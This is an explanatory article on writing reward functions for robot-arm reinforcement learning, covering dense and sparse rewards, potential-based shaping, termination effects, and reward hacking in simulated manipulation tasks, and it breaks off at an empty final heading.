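# Hand-designed reward functions in robotic manipulation learning

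## How a reward function for a robot arm is written

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula called the reward function gives the result a numerical score, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. In robotic manipulation, which covers grasping, moving and assembling objects, engineers have usually written the reward function by hand. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this work as slow, brittle and dominated by trial and error.

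### States, actions and returns

Training runs in time steps of a fraction of a second. At each step, the program receives a description of the situation, called the state, and outputs an action. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* documents a typical example, a simulated task for the Franka Panda, a seven-jointed arm with a two-fingered gripper. The state contains the joint angles and speeds, the cube's position and orientation, its target position, and the previous action. The action consists of eight numbers, one to shift each of the seven joints and one to open or close the gripper. The policy is the learned rule that maps state to action, in practice a neural network.

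An episode is one attempt at the task, from a fresh starting position to success or a time limit. The reward function produces a number r at every step, and training maximises the return, the sum of those numbers over the rest of the episode with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.95 for a group of tabletop tasks, so a reward 50 steps away counts for about 8% as much as the same reward received immediately. A policy trained this way strongly favors rewards it can get soon.

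The task metric measures whether the robot did what people want, and it is separate from the reward. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, the program behind a common simulated cube task, one function computes the metric and another computes the training reward. The metric is yes or no, and it is yes only when the cube's centre is within 2.5 cm of the goal and the arm is nearly motionless. The reward is a graded sum of several terms. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the two agree, so an engineer who wants agreement has to design for it.

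### A reward for moving one cube

Suppose an arm must pick up a cube and set it down on a mark elsewhere on the table. Success means that the cube rests on the table within 2.5 cm of the mark and the arm is still. A hand-written reward for this job could have six parts, with made-up but ordinary weights:

- Reaching: 1 × (1 − tanh 5d), where d is the distance in metres from gripper to cube. The tanh function squashes distance so that this term is 1 at contact, 0.54 at 10 cm and 0.09 at 30 cm.
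- Grasp: 1 while the fingers hold the cube.
- Lift: 2 × height ÷ 10 cm, up to a maximum of 2, only while the fingers hold the cube.
- Goal: 4 × (1 − tanh 5D), where D is the distance from cube to mark, again only during a grasp.
- Success: 10 when the cube passes the success test.
- Effort: −0.05 × (the sum of squared joint speeds + the squared change in the action since the last step).

Here is the reward at three moments. At the start, the gripper is 30 cm from the cube and moving fast. Midway through the carry, the arm holds the cube 6 cm up and 25 cm from the mark. At the end, the cube is on the table 1 cm from the mark, with the fingers still around it.

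| Term | Start | Carrying | Placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.095 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Grasp | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Lift | 0 | 1.200 | 0 |
| Goal | 0 | 0.607 | 3.800 |
| Success | 0 | 0 | 10.000 |
| Effort | −0.075 | −0.050 | 0 |
| Total | 0.020 | 3.707 | 15.750 |

At the start of training, the effort penalty cancels most of the reward. Doubling its weight would make the first column negative, when the policy has not yet learned to do more than move about. MotrixLab avoids this by setting the weight on joint speed and abrupt changes of action to 0.0001 for the first 10,000 training steps and 0.1 after that. Penalties of this kind are standard, and the simulation library mjlab includes functions for squared motor force, joint speed, joint acceleration and change of action.

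The constant inside the tanh matters as much as the weights do. With a constant of 5, moving the gripper from 30 cm to 29 cm raises the reaching term by about 0.009. With 10, the same movement raises it by only about 0.001, so a distant gripper gets almost no guidance. ManiSkill uses 5, while *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for the SAPIEN simulator, uses 10.

Designers of near-identical tasks have chosen very different weights. MotrixLab gives up to 1.5 for approaching the cube, 30 for lifting it and a bonus of 200 for closing in on the target. robosuite, a library of simulated manipulation tasks, gives up to 1 for reaching, 0.25 for the grasp and 1 for the lift. The SAPIEN tutorial uses a reaching term, a lifting term and 100 on success, and describes such definitions as "usually heuristically designed", meaning that designers start with a rule of thumb and adjust it. Reward functions for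 robot hands have more terms. *Cyclops Reorient β Reward Weight Ablations*, a record of tuning runs for a task in which a hand turns an object, starts from ten, including 30 for orientation, −100 for letting the object escape and 11.4 for holding the pose. Two of the ten have a weight of zero. The 11.4 looks like a result of tuning, since it is hard to see what calculation would yield it.

### Why success alone is hard to learn from

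Since the goal is success, a designer could instead give a reward of 1 for success and nothing otherwise. This is a sparse reward, which the robot receives only when it completes the task or a clearly defined stage of it. The six-part formula above is a dense reward, which gives graded feedback at most steps. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) gives examples of both for a simulated humanoid learning to stand. The sparse reward is 1 once the body's centre of mass is above 0.5 units, while the dense reward is the height of the centre of mass.

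The sparse version makes it hard for training to get started, because an untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. If, for illustration, random movement brings the open fingers round the cube in one episode in 100, the fingers then close at the right moment one time in 20, and the arm then carries the cube to the mark and stops there one time in 1,000, the policy will succeed on average once in two million episodes. Until the first success, every episode has a return of exactly zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for favouring one movement over another. For comparison, Lee and colleagues used 50 million simulated steps for each tabletop task, which is one million episodes at 50 steps an episode.

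Across 12 ManiSkill tasks, policies trained on the success signal alone succeeded 17% of the time on average. Policies trained on the hand-written dense rewards that come with the tasks, using the same algorithm and number of steps, averaged 74%.

Rewarding each completed stage of a task can be enough for a robot arm to learn it. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), a simulated arm stacked blocks with the help of recorded human demonstrations. The method succeeded 1% of the time when the reward came only once all four blocks were in place, and 91% of the time when the reward rose with each block in place. The second reward was still sparse, and its formula was only slightly different.

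How hard it is to learn from a sparse reward also depends on the episode's time limit, the starting positions and the arm's freedom of movement. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal by chance and found that the count predicted whether learning would succeed. They settled on ten hits in 20,000 steps as enough for their own robot tasks. Adjusting the time limit changed the count substantially, even with the same reward. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), roboticists often restrict an arm's range of motion so that random movement is more likely to end in a grasp. That work left all nine joints free and instead restored earlier simulator states so that exploration could resume from promising positions. With a sparse reward, the arm learned to put an object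 on each of four shelves in 99% of trials.

Most engineers have instead added terms. They usually write a reward, train the arm, watch the result on video, then edit the reward and repeat. If the arm hovers beside the cube without closing its fingers, the engineer raises the grasp bonus. If it bats the cube towards the mark, the engineer makes the goal term conditional on a grasp, as in the formula above. If the motion is violent, the engineer raises the effort penalty, but may have to lower it again if the arm stops reaching. All of these edits specify how to do the task, whereas Sutton and Barto advise in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that a goal should specify what we want to achieve and not how.

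### A reward that is hard to learn from and a reward that is wrong

When a trained arm does the wrong thing, people tend to say that the reward was bad. That can mean two quite different faults.

A reward may be correct but hard to learn from, so that training fails to find the intended policy even though that policy would maximize the reward. Vasan and colleagues study a clear example, a reward of −1 at every step until the robot reaches the goal. The policy that reaches the goal fastest earns the highest return, as the designer wants, but a robot that never happens to reach the goal during training learns nothing from the reward. More training, better exploration, demonstrations or an easier starting position may fix this.

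A reward function may be misspecified, meaning that the behaviour with the highest return is not the intended one. More training does not fix this, because a better optimiser will find the wrong behaviour more reliably.

The cube reward can acquire this second fault if the episode ends at the first success, as in the SAPIEN tutorial, so that the arm receives the success bonus only once. An arm that holds the cube still 10 cm above the mark receives 0.95 for reaching, 1 for the grasp, 2 for the lift and 2.15 for nearness to the mark, or about 6.10 a step. With 40 steps left and a discount factor of 0.99, that adds up to roughly 202. An arm that sets the cube down receives 15.75 and the episode ends. The best policy under this reward is therefore to hold the cube in the air for as long as possible, and even a correct learning algorithm can produce this behavior. If the episode instead continues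 and the arm receives the bonus at every step, placing the cube is much better, at 15.75 a step compared with 6.10, even though the six terms and their weights are the same.

A reward can be designed so that an arm gains more by finishing the task than by stalling just short of it. In robosuite's pick-and-place task, the reward is the value of the highest stage reached, not a sum: at most 0.1 for reaching, 0.35 for a grasp, up to 0.5 for lifting, up to 0.7 for hovering over the bin, and 1 for an object in the bin. Episodes have a fixed length, so an arm that hovers to the end always earns less than one that releases the object into the bin early. ManiSkill adds its terms, which total at most 4, but replaces the sum with 5 on success. Potential-based shaping is a mathematical method for adding guidance without changing the best policy. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping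 in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a common approach.

To help tell a misspecified reward from a failure in training, a designer can script the intended behaviour, or record a person steering the arm through it, and compare its return with the trained policy's. If the policy's return is higher, the reward is misspecified. If it is lower, training has fallen short, but the reward could also be wrong, because some unseen third behaviour may have a higher return than both.

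A sparse reward can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that was instructed to push a box to a target with its hands. During their automated search for a reward, one policy leaned its torso on the box and pushed. It passed the benchmark's success test every time because the test checks where the box ends up. A sparse reward based on that test alone would therefore have rewarded pushing with the torso.

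### Where engineers still write rewards by hand

In 2025 and 2026, hand-written rewards are still common in simulation, especially for many-fingered hands and humanoids. This is partly because reward code needs the positions of objects, which a simulator supplies exactly. The trained policy does not need the reward, so it can run on a physical robot that has only cameras. Lin, Sachdev and colleagues (2025) trained a two-handed humanoid this way in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids*. They broke each task into "contact goals", which reward fingertips for getting close to chosen points on an object, and "object goals", which penalise the object's distance from where it should be. Passing an object between hands has four stages: one hand touches the object, the object rises to a point near the other hand, the other hand touches it, and the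 object moves to its destination.

Lin and colleagues note that for walking robots, variations on a single reward cover many tasks of interest. Manipulation has no such shared reward, so each new task tends to need new terms. They also acknowledge that a well-defined reward does not guarantee learning. They still had to split hard tasks into easier ones and start episodes from hand poses that people had recorded, using less than 30 seconds of recordings per task.

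Elsewhere, other methods are replacing hand-written rewards. Language models now write and revise reward code, and both automated methods that Lee and colleagues tested beat the hand-written rewards on the 12 tabletop tasks. On physical robots, the state variables that reward code depends on are noisy or missing, so researchers increasingly train a reward model to judge progress from camera images. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this shift. A third approach is to start with large robot models that have already learned from demonstrations and use reinforcement learning only to improve them, as in RLinf's *RL with IsaacLab*, a guide to stacking cubes with a simulated Franka arm. If a model sometimes succeeds before reinforcement learning begins, it has much less need of a reaching term.

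Teams want to know how much the reward contributed to a result, good or bad, but they commonly change other things at the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate. For example, an undated post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, describes a lifting task that a Franka arm had learned. The user then swapped in a different robot, changed where the object could appear and removed a reward term. The new arm would go close to the object but never pick it up. Any of the three changes, or a combination of them, could be responsible. Published results often have the same problem on a larger scale, because papers introduce a new reward together with a new algorithm, new settings and a new robot.

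## What theory says about adding reward terms

An added reward term can help training find the policy the designer wants, but it can also make the reward misspecified. Most of the mathematics concerns the second effect, which a designer can often work out on paper before training.

### A helpful term that makes waiting pay

The six-part cube reward could make hovering pay better than finishing when success ended the episode. Two terms are enough to work out when this happens. Suppose that setting the cube down at the goal pays 10 and ends the episode, and that the designer has added a reward of 1 for every step on which the arm holds the cube near the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, an arm that waits there for ever collects

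1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100

whereas an arm that finishes immediately collects 10. The best policy is never to put the cube down.

A time limit doesn't remove the problem. Waiting one step and then finishing gives a return of 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, compared with 10 for finishing immediately, and the same comparison applies at the next step. The best policy under a time limit is therefore to hold the cube until the last step and then let go, which is hard to learn for a policy whose inputs don't include a clock. In general, delaying gives a higher return if the per-step term is larger than (1 − γ) times the finishing bonus, a threshold of 0.1 in this example. The designer could fix the example by cutting the term to 0.05 or raising the bonus above 100, but even experienced designers tend to overlook how a small term accumulates.

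The same fault occurs in reward code written by language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A bonus that the robot can collect only once does not accumulate, but it can still change which route to the goal is best.

An agent can also collect such a term by repeating a movement. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, with a reward for driving towards it and no penalty for driving away. The bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a numerical example in which each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step in the right direction adds 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting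 the agent can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a case closer to manipulation, in which a soccer robot rewarded for getting the ball learns to vibrate against it without ever trying to score.

### Paying for a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which assigns a number to each state and would normally be higher for states closer to success. Whenever the robot moves from a state s to the next state s′, it receives the task reward plus

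F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls. To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second. The γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and only its two ends survive:

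γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, the first of these terms goes to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. As Klassen points out, this also means that a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

This example uses the waiting arm again and starts with the cube already near the goal. The potential is zero after the arm has placed the cube and the episode has ended. In the last two columns, the potential for holding the cube near the goal is 100 and −100, respectively.

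| Policy | Task reward alone | Plus 1 per step | Potential of 100 | Potential of −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 10 | 10 | −90 | 110 |
| Hold for 50 steps, then finish | 6.05 | 45.55 | −93.95 | 106.05 |
| Hold for ever | 0 | 100 | −100 | 100 |

Finishing at once is best in both potential columns, and by the same margins as under the task reward alone. In the last column, holding the cube earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 per step, the same as under the flawed bonus. A steady reward for waiting is harmless if the reward for finishing is correspondingly larger, and here finishing earns 110 because the arm moves from a state with a potential of −100 to one with a potential of 0.

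The dense rewards in ManiSkill and MotrixLab mostly reward the robot at every step for being in a good position. A designer could instead use the same formulas as a potential Φ and reward only the discounted change in Φ. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) does this for manipulation, using a learned estimate of task progress as the potential and adding a reward of 1 for completing the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the guarantee doesn't require the potential to be accurate. The cancellation also doesn't depend on what the policy can see, so a simulator can compute Φ from exact object positions while the policy works from camera images.

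Sources disagree about how widely engineers use this. Parr tells students that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) says that practitioners rarely use it and mostly rely on hand-tuned rewards that may be biased. The manipulation libraries described earlier fit the second account better.

Parr also mentions that people sometimes leave out the discount factor and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which breaks the cancellation. With a potential of 100 in the example, holding the cube would then give a reward of 0 per step and finishing would give 10 − 100 = −90, so the best policy would once again be to wait forever.

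### How the episode ends

Because robot training episodes end, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish, and it depends on the final state, which the policy can influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this term makes the worse of two endings look better. One ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With a starting potential of 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, the shaped return is 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 for the first ending and 990 for the second. The second has the higher shaped return for any discount factor above about 0.1.

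Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops, including when it runs out of time. Suppose the programmer of the waiting arm uses a potential of 100 and sets it to zero on success, but not when a 50-step time limit ends the episode. Holding the cube until the time limit is then worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 100 − 100 = −39.5, compared with −90 for finishing. The arm should therefore wait again, even though the formula for F is now correct.

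Dropping the last shaping reward altogether doesn't fix the problem. Grześ had suggested it in earlier work but shows here that it fails, because the sum then depends on the potential of the state just before the end. *AtomicRL* (2026), a system for long manipulation tasks, nevertheless sets its progress-based shaping to zero on every terminal transition, including timeouts. An arm that runs out of time late in the task therefore keeps some credit for its progress. This need not do any harm, and the system also anneals the weight on shaping during training. If that weight reaches zero, the last stage of training uses only the sparse task reward, but the 1999 theorem doesn't cover the shaped reward used before then.

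Suppose the task reward is zero everywhere except at the goal. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, all episodes that start in the same state and miss the goal have the same return, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes. An arm that knocks the cube off the table gets the same return as one that carries it to within a centimetre of the mark. The shaping can still help an algorithm that learns from individual steps, but not one that only compares returns. The paper therefore keeps the final potentials, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed.

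### In what sense the condition is necessary

The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also says that the potential form is necessary to guarantee that the best policy stays the same, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant. Any other kind of added term would change the best policy in some possible environment, but not necessarily in the one at hand. A reward of 0.05 per step for holding the cube isn't a potential difference, but finishing at once remains the best policy in the example.

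Knowledge of the task can therefore justify terms that the theorem doesn't cover. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews several wider families of safe terms, including one that takes back every bonus before the episode ends. These families have their own conditions, such as finite episodes.

An effort penalty, such as one on squared joint speed, isn't a potential difference, and a designer usually doesn't want it to cancel out, because smooth motion is part of what people want from the arm. The penalty then belongs in the task reward, and someone has to decide how much speed or reliability to give up for smoothness. The theorem takes the task reward as given, including that tradeoff.

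### What an unchanged best policy leaves open

A bad potential can slow learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) says that such a potential can direct exploration away from useful states and delay learning arbitrarily. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), which uses potentials for manipulation on real robots, presents faster convergence as a consequence of invariance. But the theorem shows only that the objective is unaltered, so the speed has to come from a good potential.

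According to Bahrpeyma, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding potential-based shaping to a learner that keeps a table with one estimated return for each action in each state is equivalent to starting the table at Φ instead of at zero. How much the shaping helps therefore depends on how close Φ is to the true returns. The ideal potential is the highest return obtainable from each state, though a designer who knew it would have no need to train. For the waiting arm, it is 10, so finishing gives a reward of 10 − 10 = 0 and waiting gives 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1. The learner can then identify the better action from the next reward alone.

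This equivalence doesn't fully hold for neural networks. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding a constant to the potential changes how well shaping works in deep reinforcement learning, although in theory it only shifts every return equally. The two potentials in the table suggest why. If all other unfinished states shift along with the holding state, the potentials of 100 and −100 differ only by a constant, but an arm that has never finished the task loses 1 per step for holding with the first and gains 1 per step with the second. The network has to learn from these rewards long before its training data show how they cancel.

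Shaping has failed outright in some gridworlds, where a program moves between squares on a board. In one test in *RECREG* (2026), shaping with automatically generated potentials made learning slightly unstable and led to a suboptimal policy. With another learning algorithm, training collapsed to the safest available policy, which earned no reward. These results don't contradict the theorem, because shaping left the best policy unchanged even though the algorithms didn't find it.

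Training in practice stops well before the optimum, and reward shaping influences where it stops. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient methods, which make an output more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the current average. If a poor output starts out more likely than the best one and earns a middling reward, training can stall around it, even though the best output has the highest reward. The analysis treats each output as a single choice, so it applies to robot arms only by analogy, but a grasp-and-hold policy that is easy to find by chance and earns partial credit seems to fit.

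By the same theorem, potential-based shaping also preserves any flaws in the task reward. In the earlier box-pushing example, the success test accepted a humanoid that pushed with its torso. Shaping of this kind would not change the difference in return between pushing with the torso and pushing with the hands.

Learned potentials complicate this because they change during training. Bahrpeyma explains that the guarantee can still hold, provided that the program uses the same potential value when the robot arrives in a state as when it leaves. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. If the program then recomputes the arrival potential with a newer model but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel.

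### When shaping reduces exploration

Gupta and colleagues study whether shaping can provably reduce the amount of experience a learner needs, a question the invariance theorem doesn't address. Their learner receives an estimate of the highest return obtainable from each state. The estimate may be wrong, but multiplying it by some factor β must give a number at least as high as the true value. The learner uses the estimate to scale its bonus for trying unfamiliar actions and to cap its optimistic guesses about what those actions might lead to. The estimate is never added to the reward.

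Suppose the best return from the arm's current position is 8, and the estimate caps the return at 5 if the arm swings away from the table. An ordinary optimistic learner would have to explore everything beyond that swing before ruling it out. With this estimate, the cap applies from the start, so the learner stops swinging away after a limited number of tries and never visits positions reachable only that way. The number of tries needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two returns, so a gap of 3 requires far fewer tries than a gap of 0.3.

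The theorem bounds the regret, which is the total return lost over training compared with acting optimally. The bound's main term grows with the square root of the product of the number of episodes and the number of states that the estimate could not rule out. Ruling out half of the states lowers this term by about 29%, and ruling out 99% lowers it by 90%.

Simulations in small mazes agreed with the analysis. Gupta and colleagues made imperfect value estimates by multiplying the true values by random factors. Shaping helped most when the start lay between two corridors, only one of which led to the goal, because the learner could ignore the other. The gain was smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to ignore. Poor estimates slowed progress considerably in corridors, where there are few routes, but in an open grid only very poor estimates did much harm.

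The result explains how guidance can reduce the experience needed for learning, but its setting differs considerably from that of a hand-tuned arm reward. It assumes a table of states and a known task reward. Dividing the range of each of seven joints into ten would give ten million arm positions, before counting the cube's positions. A typical dense reward also adds reward during training rather than capping optimism, so an engineer can't use the bound to estimate how much experience a reaching term will save.

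### When a proxy reward is hackable

Many hand-written rewards are not potential-based and are only proxies for a true reward that nobody has written down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the return under the proxy while decreasing it under the true reward.

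The waiting arm is an example of such a pair. Suppose A finishes at once and B holds the cube forever. Under the true reward, A earns 10 and B earns 0. Under the proxy that adds 1 per step, A still earns 10, but B earns 100.

Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable. If all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive constant both produce unhackable proxies because they preserve the whole ranking.

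Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but hackable if it can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen for certain has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0, while cleaning only the attic with probability one half has a true value and a proxy value of 0.5, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The general proof also relies on randomness. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and small changes in those frequencies can always raise the return under one reward while lowering it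 under the other.

The result still holds when only policies that score well on the proxy are considered, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, where every true reward has some proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. This exception is of limited use for robot learning, where training adjusts the weights of a neural network continuously and most algorithms add randomness to explore.

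This does not mean that most proxies fail. Changing the weight on an effort penalty from 0.05 to 0.051 will almost always make the old and new rewards a hackable pair, although few people would notice any difference in the arm. The definition does not take into account how much worse B is than A or how likely training is to move from one to the other. It also counts pairs in which a policy that nobody would ever find has a low proxy return and a high true return. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related criticism that knowing two rewards are hackable is not enough to determine whether the policy that training produces will be good or bad.

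*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than a base policy achieves, such as the policy a team already has. If the existing policy finishes the task half the time and the new one only makes the arm hover, that is reward hacking. It would not be reward hacking if the new policy finished every time by a slightly longer route than the ideal. A proxy that correlates well with the true reward under the base policy can still be hackable, because optimisation takes the robot into situations where the correlation may not hold.

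### Accurate reward models and poor policies

The same difficulty affects rewards that a network learns from data. Engineers usually judge a reward model by its average error on a test set. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently low error guarantees a good policy, but how low the error must be depends on which situations the data cover. For any fixed level of error, however small, there are plausible datasets for which a model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with a much lower true return than the best one. Keeping the new policy close to an earlier one, a common precaution, doesn't remove the problem in general.

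Suppose a model scores camera images for whether the gripper holds the cube, and it is right on 999 of 1,000 test images, an error rate of 0.1%. In the one it gets wrong, the fingers block the camera's view of the cube, and the model scores the image as a firm grasp. If blocking the view is easier than grasping, an arm trained on these scores can learn to do it in every episode, and the model will then be wrong nearly all the time. The 0.1% error rate was accurate for the test images, but the trained policy produces a different mix of images.

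### What a designer can check before training

Before running a simulation of a manipulation task, an engineer can use theory to work out whether hovering earns more reward than finishing, whether repeatedly touching and releasing an object yields a net gain in reward, and whether a timeout lets the arm keep reward that should have been cancelled. Checking every such possibility by hand isn't feasible for a task with many contacts. Potentials are useful in practice because they make the whole class of added terms safe without requiring a list of the ways to exploit them.

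These theorems do not show whether the task reward itself captures what people want, so somebody has to watch the arm to find out. They also do not predict how many training steps a neural network will need under different rewards, or which imperfect policy it will have reached when training stops. To measure these differences, researchers have to train with each reward while keeping the algorithm, its settings and the robot the same.

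## Experiments that change only the reward when learning from scratch

Researchers who compare rewards on one task with one algorithm start each run from an untrained policy. They repeat the training for each reward with several random initial networks, because runs with otherwise identical settings can give very different results. They also need to judge all the policies by the same measure, such as the success rate, since returns computed under different rewards aren't comparable.

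### Four rewards for stacking a brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three movable fingers, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. They compared a sparse reward with three composite rewards, which also give credit for earlier stages of the task. They trained ten networks for each reward and retuned only the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network.

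| Reward | What earns reward at each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 if the bricks are stacked | No progress |
| Grasp | 0.25 if the brick is at least 3 cm off the table, 1 if stacked | Learns to grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp | 0.125 if the fingers are close to the brick, then 0.25 and 1 as above | Learns to grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Full composite | The same stages, plus graded amounts: up to 0.125 for approaching the brick, and 0.25 to 0.5 for carrying it towards the other one | Learns to stack |

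With the full composite reward, the arm learned the task in under 10 million steps.

Ignoring discounting, stacking the brick earns the most reward under all four reward functions, which differed in whether training found that behavior. For example, an arm that lifts the brick at step 50 and holds it to the end earns 0.25 a step, or 25 in total. If it instead stacks the brick at step 60, it earns 2.5 while carrying it and then 1 a step for 90 steps, or 92.5 in total.

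Under the reach-and-grasp reward, an arm holding the brick gets 0.25 per step wherever it moves, so it has to line up the two bricks by chance. This is the original sparse-reward problem at a later stage. The full composite reward adds a carrying term to guide the arm at that stage, but it also adds a graded reaching term, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the carrying term. However, an arm that could already grasp probably needed little more help with reaching.

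An arm that holds the brick also risks losing reward by trying to stack it. With 90 steps left, holding on earns 22.5 and a successful stack earns 90, but a failed attempt that leaves the brick out of reach earns nothing. If failures do this, trying to stack lowers the average return until at least one attempt in four succeeds. Popov and colleagues encountered a version of this problem while designing their rewards. One arm did not stack because the grasp reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Another design led to a grasp unsuitable for stacking, and a third led to an arm that only flipped the brick.

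### The same rewards from other starting positions

Popov and colleagues then kept the four rewards and changed where episodes began. When some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper, the sparse reward still failed, but results improved with all three composite rewards. Even with the grasp reward, some networks now learned to stack.

A further test started episodes at random points along the path of a policy that could already do the task, and cut training episodes to 50 steps. Every network learned to stack within 1 million steps from the sparse reward alone. The full composite reward needed much more experience from ordinary starts, but this method required an existing policy or a human demonstrator to supply the starting points.

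A recent method, OmniReset, avoids that requirement. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) use a program to generate starting positions that cover many kinds of contact between robot and object. They report solving a broad class of manipulation tasks with minimal reward engineering, no demonstrations and the same algorithm settings for all of them.

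Whether a sparse reward works also depends on how much the algorithm learns from each step. On the easier task of stacking a brick that was already in the gripper, Popov and colleagues used only the sparse reward and varied how often the network updated. With one update per simulated step, they saw no progress after 1 million steps, but with 40, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced a method that learns from a failed attempt by treating the place where the object ended up as the goal. With it, an arm learned to push, slide, and pick and place objects from sparse rewards alone, while the unmodified algorithm failed. A finding that a sparse reward doesn't work is therefore specific to the algorithm and starting positions used.

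### How often the learner sees a success

Vasan and colleagues support their rule of thumb, ten chance successes in 20,000 steps, with a simple calculation. Their algorithm stores the last 100,000 steps and draws 256 of them at random for each update. At ten successes per 20,000 steps, the store holds about 50 successes, so roughly one update in eight includes one. At one success per 20,000 steps, only about one update in 80 does. With a reward based on distance, learning doesn't depend on these rare successes, because nearly every stored step shows whether the arm got closer.

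One experiment trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target with three different rewards, using the same algorithm settings and 30 runs for each. The first reward was the negative of the distance to the target, or 1 inside the target. The second was 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. The third was −1 at every step until the arm reached the target and almost stopped. Learning was fastest with the first reward, and slowest and most variable with the third.

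The ranking reversed by the end of training. Policies trained with the constant −1 reward reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed there longer. On the hard version, they also earned more distance reward than the policies trained to maximise it. A dense reward can therefore speed up early learning but produce a worse final policy.

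The reward wasn't quite the only difference, because episodes with the constant −1 ended on arrival at the target, while the others always ran for 1,000 steps. On two physical arms, a UR5 and a Franka, a reward for keeping the target large and central in the camera image replaced the distance reward. Policies trained with −1 were only marginally faster than those trained with the image reward.

### Telling a good action from a bad one

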